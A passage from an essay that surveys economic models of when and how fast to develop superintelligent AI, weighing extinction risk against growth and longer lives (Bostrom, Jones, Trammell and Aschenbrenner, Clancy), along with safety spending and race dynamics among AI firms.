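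These calculations depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this. In his scenario, which he fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, a lab that put all its computing power into safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months, faster than any rate in the table above. If safety research instead reduces the danger by only 1 percent a year, Bostrom's approach favours launching at once even at a 50 percent risk, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

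Bostrom also notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay further. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would lengthen it. If ageing soon slowed by 90 percent, waiting 50 years would harm people no more than waiting less than ten years does today. Anti-ageing research doesn't require superintelligence, so a person who fears both death and AI has a reason to spend more on it now.

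### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom opened his online post with the caveat that deciding which timeline is best overall would mean considering other important factors. He had planned to cover the long-term future too, but left it for later work that "might never get done". Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprinted the abstract, which says he takes "a person-affecting stance", a technical phrase whose meaning many readers could miss.

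A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, expected people to quote the paper in support of going faster and retreat to its caveats when challenged. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but thought it could be one part of a more complex view and that it makes sense to study such parts one at a time. That is a fair defence of the method, but people will remember the abstract's advice about when to launch.

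Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, responds more angrily in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that Bostrom published the case for haste first and left the case for the future until a time that may never come. He also thinks the paper ignores what people want, since most would not accept a large chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and many care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for others now alive, so his calculation leaves out any wish for humanity to continue.

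This is a serious problem even for someone who rejects any duty to the unborn. If living people strongly prefer that their society survive them, they would lose more from extinction than their own remaining years. The medical analogy also fails, because a surgery patient chooses the operation and leaves other people behind if they die.

Haggstrom's last objection is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A defender could answer that the people who would die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. But they would die of causes that nobody imposed on them, whereas a few people would deliberately put everyone else at risk by launching. A voter could use the argument about life expectancy to choose a side, but it doesn't give a company the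 right to decide for everyone.

### Why the same facts lead to opposite answers

Jones's formulas let us keep the facts about AI fixed and change only the values. Suppose AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, and a year of life is worth six years' consumption today. Except in the first row, AI also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk people should accept rather than never build AI.

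| Whose welfare counts, and how | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's discounting, without longer lives | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Jones's discounting, with longer lives | 59% | 34% | 29% |
| Only people now alive, without discounting | 85% | 55% | 52% |
| Everyone who will ever live, stable population, discount rate of 0.1% | 75% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

At a 5 percent risk of extinction, everyone with γ = 1 would go ahead with AI. With γ at 1.5 or 2, a person who cares only about the living would accept more than a 50 percent chance of extinction, while a person who also counts future generations would refuse at 2 percent.

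The bottom row is very different from Jones's own results for people who care about the long run. He found that when people discount the future very little, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises above 90 percent, even with γ at 3, if AI halves the death rate. The risk rises in the second case because Jones keeps the birth rate the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, he fixes the number of births instead, so doubling life expectancy doubles the number of people alive at any time. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare should accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent in exchange.

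The bottom row assumes instead that the Earth can support only so many people. Longer lives then mean fewer births rather than more people alive, so life extension doesn't increase total welfare. Whether AI's medical benefits can justify a large risk to future generations therefore depends on population limits as much as on medicine. Someone might still think that one life of 200 years is better than two of 100, but they would need a reason other than total welfare.

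Cowen belongs in the bottom row because he counts future people fully. The 0.13 percent rate that matches his horizon raises the acceptable risk only slightly, to 2.3 percent for γ = 1.5 and 0.7 percent for γ = 2. If his pluralism means that the value of wealth has no upper limit, he is closer to the first column and could accept far more risk.

A large risk in the bottom row could also be justified if AI permanently halved the danger of extinction from all other causes. Civilization would then last twice as long on average, and the acceptable risk would be about 50 percent whether γ was 1.5 or 2. Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. Growiec and Prettner agree that this would favour building it, but point out that AI could also raise the danger from other causes by helping people design pathogens. They also consider the danger from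 AI itself to be several orders of magnitude greater than the dangers it might remove.

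## Whether danger comes from standing still or from new technology

People who agree about the value of growth and survival can still disagree about how fast technology should advance, because they disagree about where the danger comes from. State risk is the danger of living with a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since a false alarm could start a war in any year even if nobody invents anything. Transition risk is the danger of developing or introducing new technology. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

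People can reduce state risk by reaching safer technology sooner. Transition risk grows with the number of dangerous steps they take, and taking the same steps later may not help. A single technology can pose both risks, as nuclear weapons have. Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger that ended with the test. The arsenals built afterward have been dangerous every year.

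The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that people thinking about state risk often wrongly assume society will stay the same if technology does. For example, opposition to nuclear power did not reduce demand for electricity, so utilities burned more coal instead. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* does not conclude that progress is safer, only that both choices carry risks that people have to weigh against each other.

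### The urn of inventions

The standard image of transition risk comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Humanity cannot put a ball back after drawing it because, as Bostrom writes, "we cannot un-invent."

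To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Other physicists would soon have found the same thing, and no government could have collected all the glass and metal. In the more hopeful version, people abandon their cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Szilard could not have known that in advance.

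Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Many such disasters would not be existential.

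On the simplest reading of the urn, speed doesn't affect whether people draw a black ball. If they are going to draw the next hundred balls anyway, drawing faster only brings any black ball among them sooner, and the only way to avoid it is to stop. But Szilard's imaginary discovery also creates a state risk, which accumulates for as long as people remain vulnerable. Bostrom notes that this period begins with the discovery and can end when people find an affordable defence. Faster progress could shorten that period.

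### Ten dangerous experiments

Suppose a civilization plans ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of destroying it. Together they carry a 9.6 percent risk, no matter how quickly the civilization runs them. Existing weapons add a 0.1 percent risk each year. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under several plans.

| Plan | Risk from experiments | Background risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
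| Ten experiments in 10 years | 9.6% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| Ten experiments in 50 years | 9.6% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| Ten experiments in 10 years, with haste raising each risk to 1.5% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| No experiments for 50 years | 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| No experiments for 500 years | 0 | 39.4% | 39.4% |

The fast schedule is safer than the slow one unless haste raises the risk of each experiment above about 1.4 percent. If the background hazard were only 0.01 percent a year, people would gain so little by hurrying that this limit would fall to about 1.04 percent.

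Whether to run the experiments at all depends on what they achieve. If they lead to technology that removes the background hazard, a civilization that refuses them is safer for about 110 years and worse off after that. If they leave the background hazard unchanged, refusing them is always safer.

### How speed changes the danger of development

In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize this problem by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of development as well as the level of technology:

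hazard = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β

As in the state-risk model, A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people don't give up for safety. Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate, or yearly danger, responds to that speed. Doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate if ζ is 1 and quadruples it if ζ is 2. If ζ is 0, speed adds no danger and only state risk remains.

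Moving twice as fast also halves the time people spend crossing any given range of technology. If nobody gives up consumption for safety, x stays at 1 and the total is:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

The exponent on speed is now ζ − 1, which produces three cases:

- ζ below 1: faster development lowers cumulative risk.
- ζ equal to 1: speed makes no difference.
- ζ above 1: faster development raises cumulative risk.

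When ζ is above 1, running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running the same experiments one after another. This could happen if people need the results of one experiment to make the next one safe.

In Jones's models, ζ is 1 and each proportional rise in technology carries the same risk, however quickly it happens. In his first AI model, growth of 10 percent a year comes with a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. If AI brought growth of 20 percent a year at a 2 percent yearly risk, people would choose to stop at the same level of consumption, reaching it in half the time and facing the same total risk.

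If development were the only source of danger, complete stagnation would be perfectly safe, but slower growth would not necessarily be safer than faster growth. With ζ at 0.5, halving the speed of development raises the cumulative risk of developing a given range of technologies by about 41 percent. Stopping removes that risk because people never reach the later technologies. An argument for a permanent halt therefore doesn't support a slowdown, in which people would still take every dangerous step.

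### What changes when people pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then bring back the planner who gives up consumption to reduce danger. When faster development raises the danger, the planner gives up more consumption, which cancels part of the increase. The table shows how doubling the speed of development changes the risk incurred while crossing a short range of technology, using their simulation's values of γ = 1.5 and β = 2. The last column applies once the planner has started giving up consumption for safety.

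| ζ | No safety response | Planner already paying for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% lower | 46% lower |
| 1 | Unchanged | 43% lower |
| 1.5 | 41% higher | 38% lower |
| 2 | Doubled | 34% lower |

With ζ at 2, the planner's response holds the rise in the yearly hazard rate to about 32 percent, when it would otherwise have quadrupled. Since people spend half as long at each level, the total falls. In general, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as:

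ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

The limit is 5 with the simulation's values and 2 if γ is 3. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than α + ζ, so that people can make themselves safer without giving up all consumption. Under that assumption, a brief acceleration always lowers risk if α is at least −1 and γ is no higher than 2, which covers the usual estimates of γ. But the higher limit applies only after safety spending begins, which happens in about 2049 in their simulation. Before then, the limit is still 1.

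The case for growth as a route to safety needs γ above 1, but a high γ weakens the planner's response to faster development. When γ is high, giving up more consumption quickly becomes painful, so the planner makes only a small extra sacrifice in response to extra danger. If ζ and β are both 2, faster development lowers risk only when γ is below 3.

The formula also exaggerates how easily people can protect themselves against several dangers at once. If halving consumption for a year halves the risk of every experiment under way, protecting against two experiments takes two years of reduced consumption when they run in successive years, but only one when they run in the same year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is reasonable for monitoring wastewater, which gives early warning of a pandemic whichever laboratory caused it. It is wrong for safety equipment that every laboratory has to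 buy. They call their model "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk and expect that in other plausible models a planner would not make faster growth safer.

### The safest speed when both dangers exist

When both standing still and new technology are dangerous, the safest growth rate is above zero and may be finite, according to the December 2025 passage that 2PM quotes. A simplified version of the problem shows how much that rate depends on the size of each danger.

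Suppose ζ is 2 and people don't adjust their safety spending. Let s be the yearly hazard from existing technology and k the yearly hazard from development at the present speed. If people move v times as fast, the hazard rate is s + kv², but they cross the same range of technology in 1/v of the time. Their total risk is therefore proportional to s/v + kv, which is smallest when:

v = √(s/k)

If existing technology and the development of new technology are equally dangerous, the present speed of development is the safest. If existing technology is four times as dangerous as development, the safest speed is twice the present one. If it is only a ninth as dangerous, the safest speed is a third of the present one.

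### How dangerous is the present?

Stern's 0.1 percent a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today's hazard rate, is an assumption, and most estimates for particular existing dangers are much lower. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe. Ord's estimates for technologies still in development are much higher. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) splits Ord's 1 in 6 risk by 2100 into 1 in 10 for AI and about 1 in 15 for everything else, or roughly 0.08 percent a year. That is close to Stern's figure, but it includes engineered pandemics, which depend heavily on future biology.

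| Danger | Estimate | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | Below 1 in 870,000 a year | Below 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war (Ord) | 1 in 1,000 per century | 0.001% |
| Everything except AI (Ord) | 1 in 15 by 2100 | 0.08% |
| All causes (Stern) | 0.1% a year | 0.1% |
| AI (Ord) | 1 in 10 by 2100 | 0.13% |

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses such figures to argue against hurrying towards superintelligent AI. It estimates that a one-year delay would cut AI risk by about 1 percent and add only about 0.0001 percent of natural risk. Including nuclear war, climate change and other existing dangers doesn't reverse the result. This is a strong argument against racing to AI to escape those dangers. But it leaves out engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent or help cause. It also depends on people using the extra year to make AI safer, because delay alone doesn't reduce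 AI risk.

The disagreement about the present came up in a discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, which Aschenbrenner, posting as leopold (2019), announced in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* on a forum for effective altruists. That November a commenter called riceissa objected that if inventions are like balls in Bostrom's urn, faster growth only draws them sooner. Riceissa also imagined a thousand-year halt in growth. In Aschenbrenner's model the hazard rate would stay constant, so catastrophe would become ever more likely over time. Riceissa expected the hazard rate to drop almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing anything dangerous.

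Another commenter, Alex HT, defended the model in May 2020, arguing that the danger in it comes from what people make rather than from what they know. Understanding synthetic biology is safe, but a world full of laboratories making exotic organisms may not be. Riceissa replied that Ord put the chance of a man-made existential catastrophe within a century at about 19 percent, and that taking out AI and unforeseen technologies and reducing the figure for engineered pandemics would leave between 0.3 and 4 percent.

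Trammell, who had supervised the draft, agreed that the hazard rate also depends on "experiments that might go wrong" and that the model left this out. But he pointed out that most of the risk Ord estimates comes from developments later in the century, so Ord's figure can't be the current rate. He guessed that if the current rate is 1 percent per century, most of it comes from existing nuclear stockpiles, climate instability and so on, and stopping growth would lower it to perhaps 0.8 percent. When riceissa asked where that figure came from, Trammell said he was just putting numbers to his guess.

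Trammell was right about the current rate, but his figures also support a temporary pause. If existing technology poses a risk of 0.8 percent per century, a ten-year halt adds less than 0.1 percentage points of risk. Anyone who expects a risk of close to 20 percent from future technologies should accept that halt if it would lower that risk by even a tenth of a percentage point. The case for a permanent halt is weaker, because at 0.8 percent per century the cumulative risk would reach 20 percent after about 28 centuries.

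The safest speed can be above or below the present one, depending on whose numbers go into the formula. With Trammell's split of 0.8 and 0.2, it is twice the present speed. It is about a sixth of the present speed if existing technology carries a risk of 0.3 percent per century, the bottom of riceissa's range, and the danger of development is Ord's 10 percent for AI. This second result treats AI as if its danger rose with the speed of technology in general, which may be wrong. Both results depend mainly on guesses about danger, and nobody has measured ζ.

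### Does science still pay?

In December 2023, Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, published one of the most detailed attempts to answer this question quantitatively, which he revised in May 2024. He compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. He focuses on engineered viruses and leaves out the danger of AI itself, because AI companies do their research largely outside the academic institutions he wanted to study.

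In Clancy's model, a "time of perils" begins around 2038, when small groups become able to make viruses deadlier than any in nature. A year without science delays it by a year but also reduces people's later income and health. A year of science raises incomes by 0.25 percent in all later years and accounts for a little over half of the usual yearly gain in life expectancy. These benefits take about 74 years to arrive, because discoveries take roughly 20 years to become technology and that technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world.

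Clancy illustrates the tradeoff with a parent who can delay the time of perils by one year and cares about a child and a grandchild. Without the delay, the child spends an extra year in danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so an added yearly chance of death d means an expected loss of 2d lifetimes. Not delaying also raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through longer life. The two balance when d is about 0.2 percent. In his fuller models, the break-even point is 0.13 to 0.15 percent.

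Clancy values a year of life at two years' income, compared with Jones's six. Using Jones's value would lower the parent's break-even point only to about 0.15 percent, because most of the gain comes from health.

Clancy takes his forecasts of d from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run dangers and revised their answers. Half were superforecasters, who have good records at short-term forecasting, and half were subject experts. He calculates that the superforecasters' answers imply an added death rate of 0.0021 percent a year, and the 14 biosecurity experts' answers imply 0.0385 percent. Covid-19 killed about 0.1 percent of the world's population in 2021, so the experts' rate is like having another such year every two and a half years. That rate is still less than a third of the break-even point, so if extinction is impossible, the benefits of science clearly outweigh the deaths.

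Accounting for extinction risk makes the result much less certain. The table shows the implied yearly risk of extinction from engineered pathogens during the time of perils, and how valuable the future must be for pausing science to be the better choice. Clancy measures this value in years of the world's present welfare.

| Forecasters | Yearly extinction risk | Future value at which pausing is better |
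|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | Above 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 1 in 4,375 | Above 95 to 470 years |

Clancy applies these thresholds to Cowen's guess that the future will last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Cowen should take the extinction risk from faster science seriously if the experts are right, but it need not be his main concern if the superforecasters are. But if he also expected people to be ten times richer, each future year would count as much as about 2.2 years today, and faster science could be a bad bet for a future of more than 10,000 years even if the superforecasters are right.

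### When faster science ends the danger

Clancy's main model treats the time of perils as a state risk, yet faster science increases the total risk. It brings forward the start of the danger but not its end, which comes only when something else, such as transformative AI, changes the world completely. He puts the chance of such a change at 2 percent a year, so the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average, and starting it a year earlier makes it about 2 percent longer. To offset this, a program that sped up science by a year would also have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent. Clancy estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 percent.

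The result reverses if science also ends the danger sooner. Clancy offers some evidence that it might. American funding for medical research roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease, and the budget for infectious diseases rose sharply after AIDS appeared and again when officials feared bioterrorism. About 5 percent of scientific papers published after May 2020 were related to Covid-19. The biosecurity experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity will fall from 0.41 percent in 2030–2050 to 0.13 percent later in the century. The superforecasters' figure barely falls, from 0.06 to 0.05 percent. A quick response to diseases that humanity survived is only modest evidence about a virus capable of killing everyone, because researchers might not get a second attempt.

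Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. Forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks. The third of participants most worried about AI also rated a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or supervolcano, 14 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 as the least worried third did. Clancy takes this as a sign of general pessimism. If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that the danger depends on further basic science and, if it does, an even chance that faster science wouldn't help to end it. Multiplying these by the one in four chance that the experts are right gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

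He declined to draw an overall verdict from that 6 percent because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. By a rough calculation, the verdict would depend on the length of the future. If the experts' extinction risk has only a 6 percent probability of applying, the future has to be worth about 16 times as much as it would if the risk certainly applied before pausing science is better. That is roughly 1,500 to 7,500 years of present welfare. Cowen's 700 or 800 more years fall below that range unless people become much better off, while Ord's million years are far above it. The calculation leaves out the chance that faster science ends the danger sooner, which would raise the threshold further.

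Clancy's inputs are also several years old. He expected AI to lower the barriers to making bioweapons, and AI models have improved greatly since he wrote. The time of perils could therefore be more dangerous than the forecasters thought, or start sooner. This progress could also make a pause in basic biology less useful, since Clancy allowed that the necessary discoveries might already exist and that only better tools might be missing.

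## Whether richer societies would pay for enough safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that growth leads to safety depends on a planner who weighs safety against consumption on everyone's behalf. In reality, governments and companies make these decisions separately, and each pays the full cost of its own caution while most of the benefit goes to others.

### Rivalry at any level of income

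Carl Shulman, who writes about existential risk, thought it a serious flaw that the 2019 draft treated policy as a single worldwide decision. In a comment that another reader quoted under leopold's announcement of the draft, he wrote that doing so means "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He argued that if countries really decided that way, they would have no nuclear arsenals, would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, and would have learned enough from the SARS outbreak to stop Covid-19 at the start.

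Part of Shulman's explanation is that even the largest country is a small fraction of the world, so it gets only a small fraction of the benefit of its safety spending. Suppose that, in the 2024 simulation, ten equal countries each choose their own safety spending and count only the benefit to their own people. Spending then starts around 2130 instead of 2049, and the hazard rate peaks at about 0.9 percent a year instead of 0.18 percent. The chance of surviving from 2024 onwards falls from about 65 percent to about 10 percent.

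Faster growth still helps these ten countries, but only slightly. A ten-year leap in technology raises their chance of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point, while an agreement to act together would raise it by about 55 points. Trammell proposed this kind of comparison in 2019 because the draft compared growth only with greater patience.

The other part of Shulman's explanation is conflict. Countries build dangerous technology because they fear that a rival will conquer them, and he expects them to do so however much they consume. Growth may make this worse, because in the model richer people are more willing to give up consumption to stay alive, and a country that feels threatened may think it needs more weapons to survive.

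Benjamin Todd asked Aschenbrenner whether extra safety spending would now do far more good than extra growth. Aschenbrenner agreed that it might, but pointed out that a single year of faster growth leaves people permanently richer and so permanently willing to pay more for safety, whereas the benefits of safety spending may fade unless it funds research with lasting results. His answer depends on willingness to pay turning into actual spending, which Shulman doubts.

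Cowen's position is harder to defend than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's because he opposes slowing AI partly on the grounds that governments cannot cooperate. If he is right, governments cannot act like the planner either, and he has little reason to expect growth to make the world safe. People who are more hopeful about cooperation can defend the link between growth and safety, but they have less reason to call a coordinated slowdown impossible.

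### Problems with the hazard formula

Thorstad objected that the 2019 draft ties existential risk to consumption. Consumption may drive the risk from climate change, but the risks from AI and engineered pandemics, which account for most of the high estimates, come from technology. Alex HT, who defended the draft on the forum, conceded part of this point. He wrote that once people know how to build a certain kind of AI, the damage might be done whether they build one or a hundred.

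In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend directly on the level of technology, so new inventions are dangerous even if consumption doesn't change. That answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but a related problem remains. With the simulation's parameter values, the hazard rate is proportional to C²/A, where C is consumption and A is technology. If consumption stays constant, every doubling of technology halves the hazard rate. This makes sense if people spend what they don't consume on effective protection, such as early detection of new diseases. But consuming less does not in itself stop someone else from using AI to design a pathogen.

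The exponents in the formula also stay the same for every danger and at every date. If safety measures are weak today but will be much stronger in the future, someone who measured β now might wrongly conclude that catastrophe is unavoidable. If today's measures work well only because the dangers are still familiar, the same measurement would underestimate the risk. The formula also leaves out the order in which inventions arrive, though a fast way of making vaccines does more good if it comes before cheap tools for making viruses.

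The model also assumes that safety policy responds to wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can happen if it doesn't, in which safety policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule however fast technology grows. Suppose the hazard starts at 10 percent a century and rises in proportion to technology, while better safety measures divide it by 4 after one century and by 9 after two. If technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative risk is 0.2 and civilization has an 82 percent chance of lasting forever. If technology grows in proportion to time or faster, catastrophe is certain. Treaties and inspection systems may well improve on a fixed schedule like this, since getting richer doesn't by itself make countries trust each other sooner.

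### How much would be worth spending?

The planner in the 2024 simulation spends nothing on safety today. Jones (2025) reached a very different answer for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking what people alive today should spend for their own sake.

Jones started from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans responded by limiting their economic activity and lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones accepts that this may not have been the right amount, but it shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid small risks of death. His earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44 percent. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than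 a year's GDP per head.

In Jones's baseline case, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, and people learn the outcome after ten years. Nobody can remove half of this risk. Spending reduces the other half, with diminishing returns:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^G

G is total spending over the ten years, measured in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The curvature of utility, γ, is 2, and the calculation excludes future generations. The table shows the share of GDP that Jones finds people should spend each year in the baseline and when he changes one assumption at a time.

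| Assumption | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| Outcome known after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then drew ten million random combinations of assumptions, with the risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the draws, mostly those with a low risk and ineffective spending, and at least 1 percent of GDP in about two thirds. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

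These shares are too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years of consumption and lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Jones values the remaining life of an average American ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, after discounting, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of its cost. The shares are too high because his equations count the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

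Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. In the baseline, people should then spend nothing if the risk is below about 2.4 percent, 8.3 percent of GDP a year if it is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent if it is 10 percent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. The survey did not ask about the next ten years, but anyone who expects a risk that high within ten years still has a case for very large spending. The model does not support the claim that a 1 percent risk justifies such spending.

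A smaller risk could still justify substantial spending if the first measures are cheap and effective. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, without special concern for the far future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They don't base their case on future generations because that argument would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, a policy democratic governments could not adopt.

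If $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as they estimate, it would save 340,000 lives on average in the United States alone. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.4 trillion, more than eight times the cost. In Jones's formula, the same money would cut the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. The two estimates differ more than twentyfold, and nobody has measured the effect of spending on AI risk. That effect may also be changing quickly. Gan reports Amodei's argument that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

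In the growth models, people pay more for safety as they get richer, but Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that an AI company should do much of its safety research early. Gan's model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programmers to outperforming the best human experts. Knowledge gained early in that period makes every later month safer, and the danger ends when the period does, so there is no benefit in waiting to be richer. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to early safety research lowers the chance to 51 percent, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. These numbers depend on guesses about how well safety research works, but the argument for starting early requires only that the danger comes soon and then passes.

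### How much do people spend now?

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His minimum of 1 percent of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists grants totaling roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 figure. The bulletin often relies on best guesses and counts some grants twice.

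AI companies probably spend more on safety in total than donors do, but they publish little about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power, and gives the company's own figures. Safety work used an estimated 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's total spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year.

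Gan cites one leading developer's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of computing spending went to purposes other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic's share is similar and all of it counts as research, its safety work uses about $1.75 billion of computing power a year. Even if five other developers did as much, the total including donations would be about $12 billion, or 0.04 percent of American GDP. That leaves out salaries and government programs, but it is only about a twenty-fifth of Jones's minimum. The 6 percent figure is hard to interpret because much safety research also makes models more capable.

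One company has promised a much larger share for safety, and some people have asked for one. In 2023, OpenAI said it would devote, over the next four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

The planner in the simulation also spends nothing on safety at this stage, so low spending alone doesn't show that the growth argument fails. But the planner waits only because the simulation assumes safety is expensive. If Shulman and Thornley are right that governments are passing up protection worth several times its price, that would support Shulman's view that rich societies can fail to buy safety even when it is a bargain.

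### Why companies race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models why AI companies might take more risk than they would like. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. When the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

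Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some AI executives warn about extinction while investing billions in the technology that might cause it.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, part of the extra resources goes to safety and the chance of doom falls, but once the number of firms passes a critical level, extra resources raise the chance of doom.

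Economists disagree about whether more competitors always make outcomes worse. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger begins with two competitors, and adding more makes all of them less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines how much risk they can all end up taking. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release AI too early in a rush to be first, but may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience.

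In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government involvement. Each firm can change its speed at any time and sees what the other does. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may happen that permanently ends both firms' profits.

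The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to show how large the danger must be. It assumes that a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 20 percent, that a rival's year of racing lowers them by about 10 percent, and that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far technology is ahead of safety.

| Speed of safety progress | Lasting restraint impossible | Both racing and restraint can last | Endless racing can't last |
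|---|---|---|---|
| Half the firms' top speed | Risk below 5% a year | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| Four fifths of top speed | Risk below 2% a year | 2% to 4% | Above 4% |

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, spread evenly over a hundred years, is about 0.1 percent a year, far too low to restrain these firms. Their shareholders stand to lose only profits, not the lives that everyone else could lose, so a risk that the public would pay heavily to avoid may not slow a company at all. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about these wider losses would find restraint easier. But if racing and being overtaken both mattered twice as much to profits, every cutoff in the table would double, so a more lucrative AI industry would slow down only at a higher level of risk.

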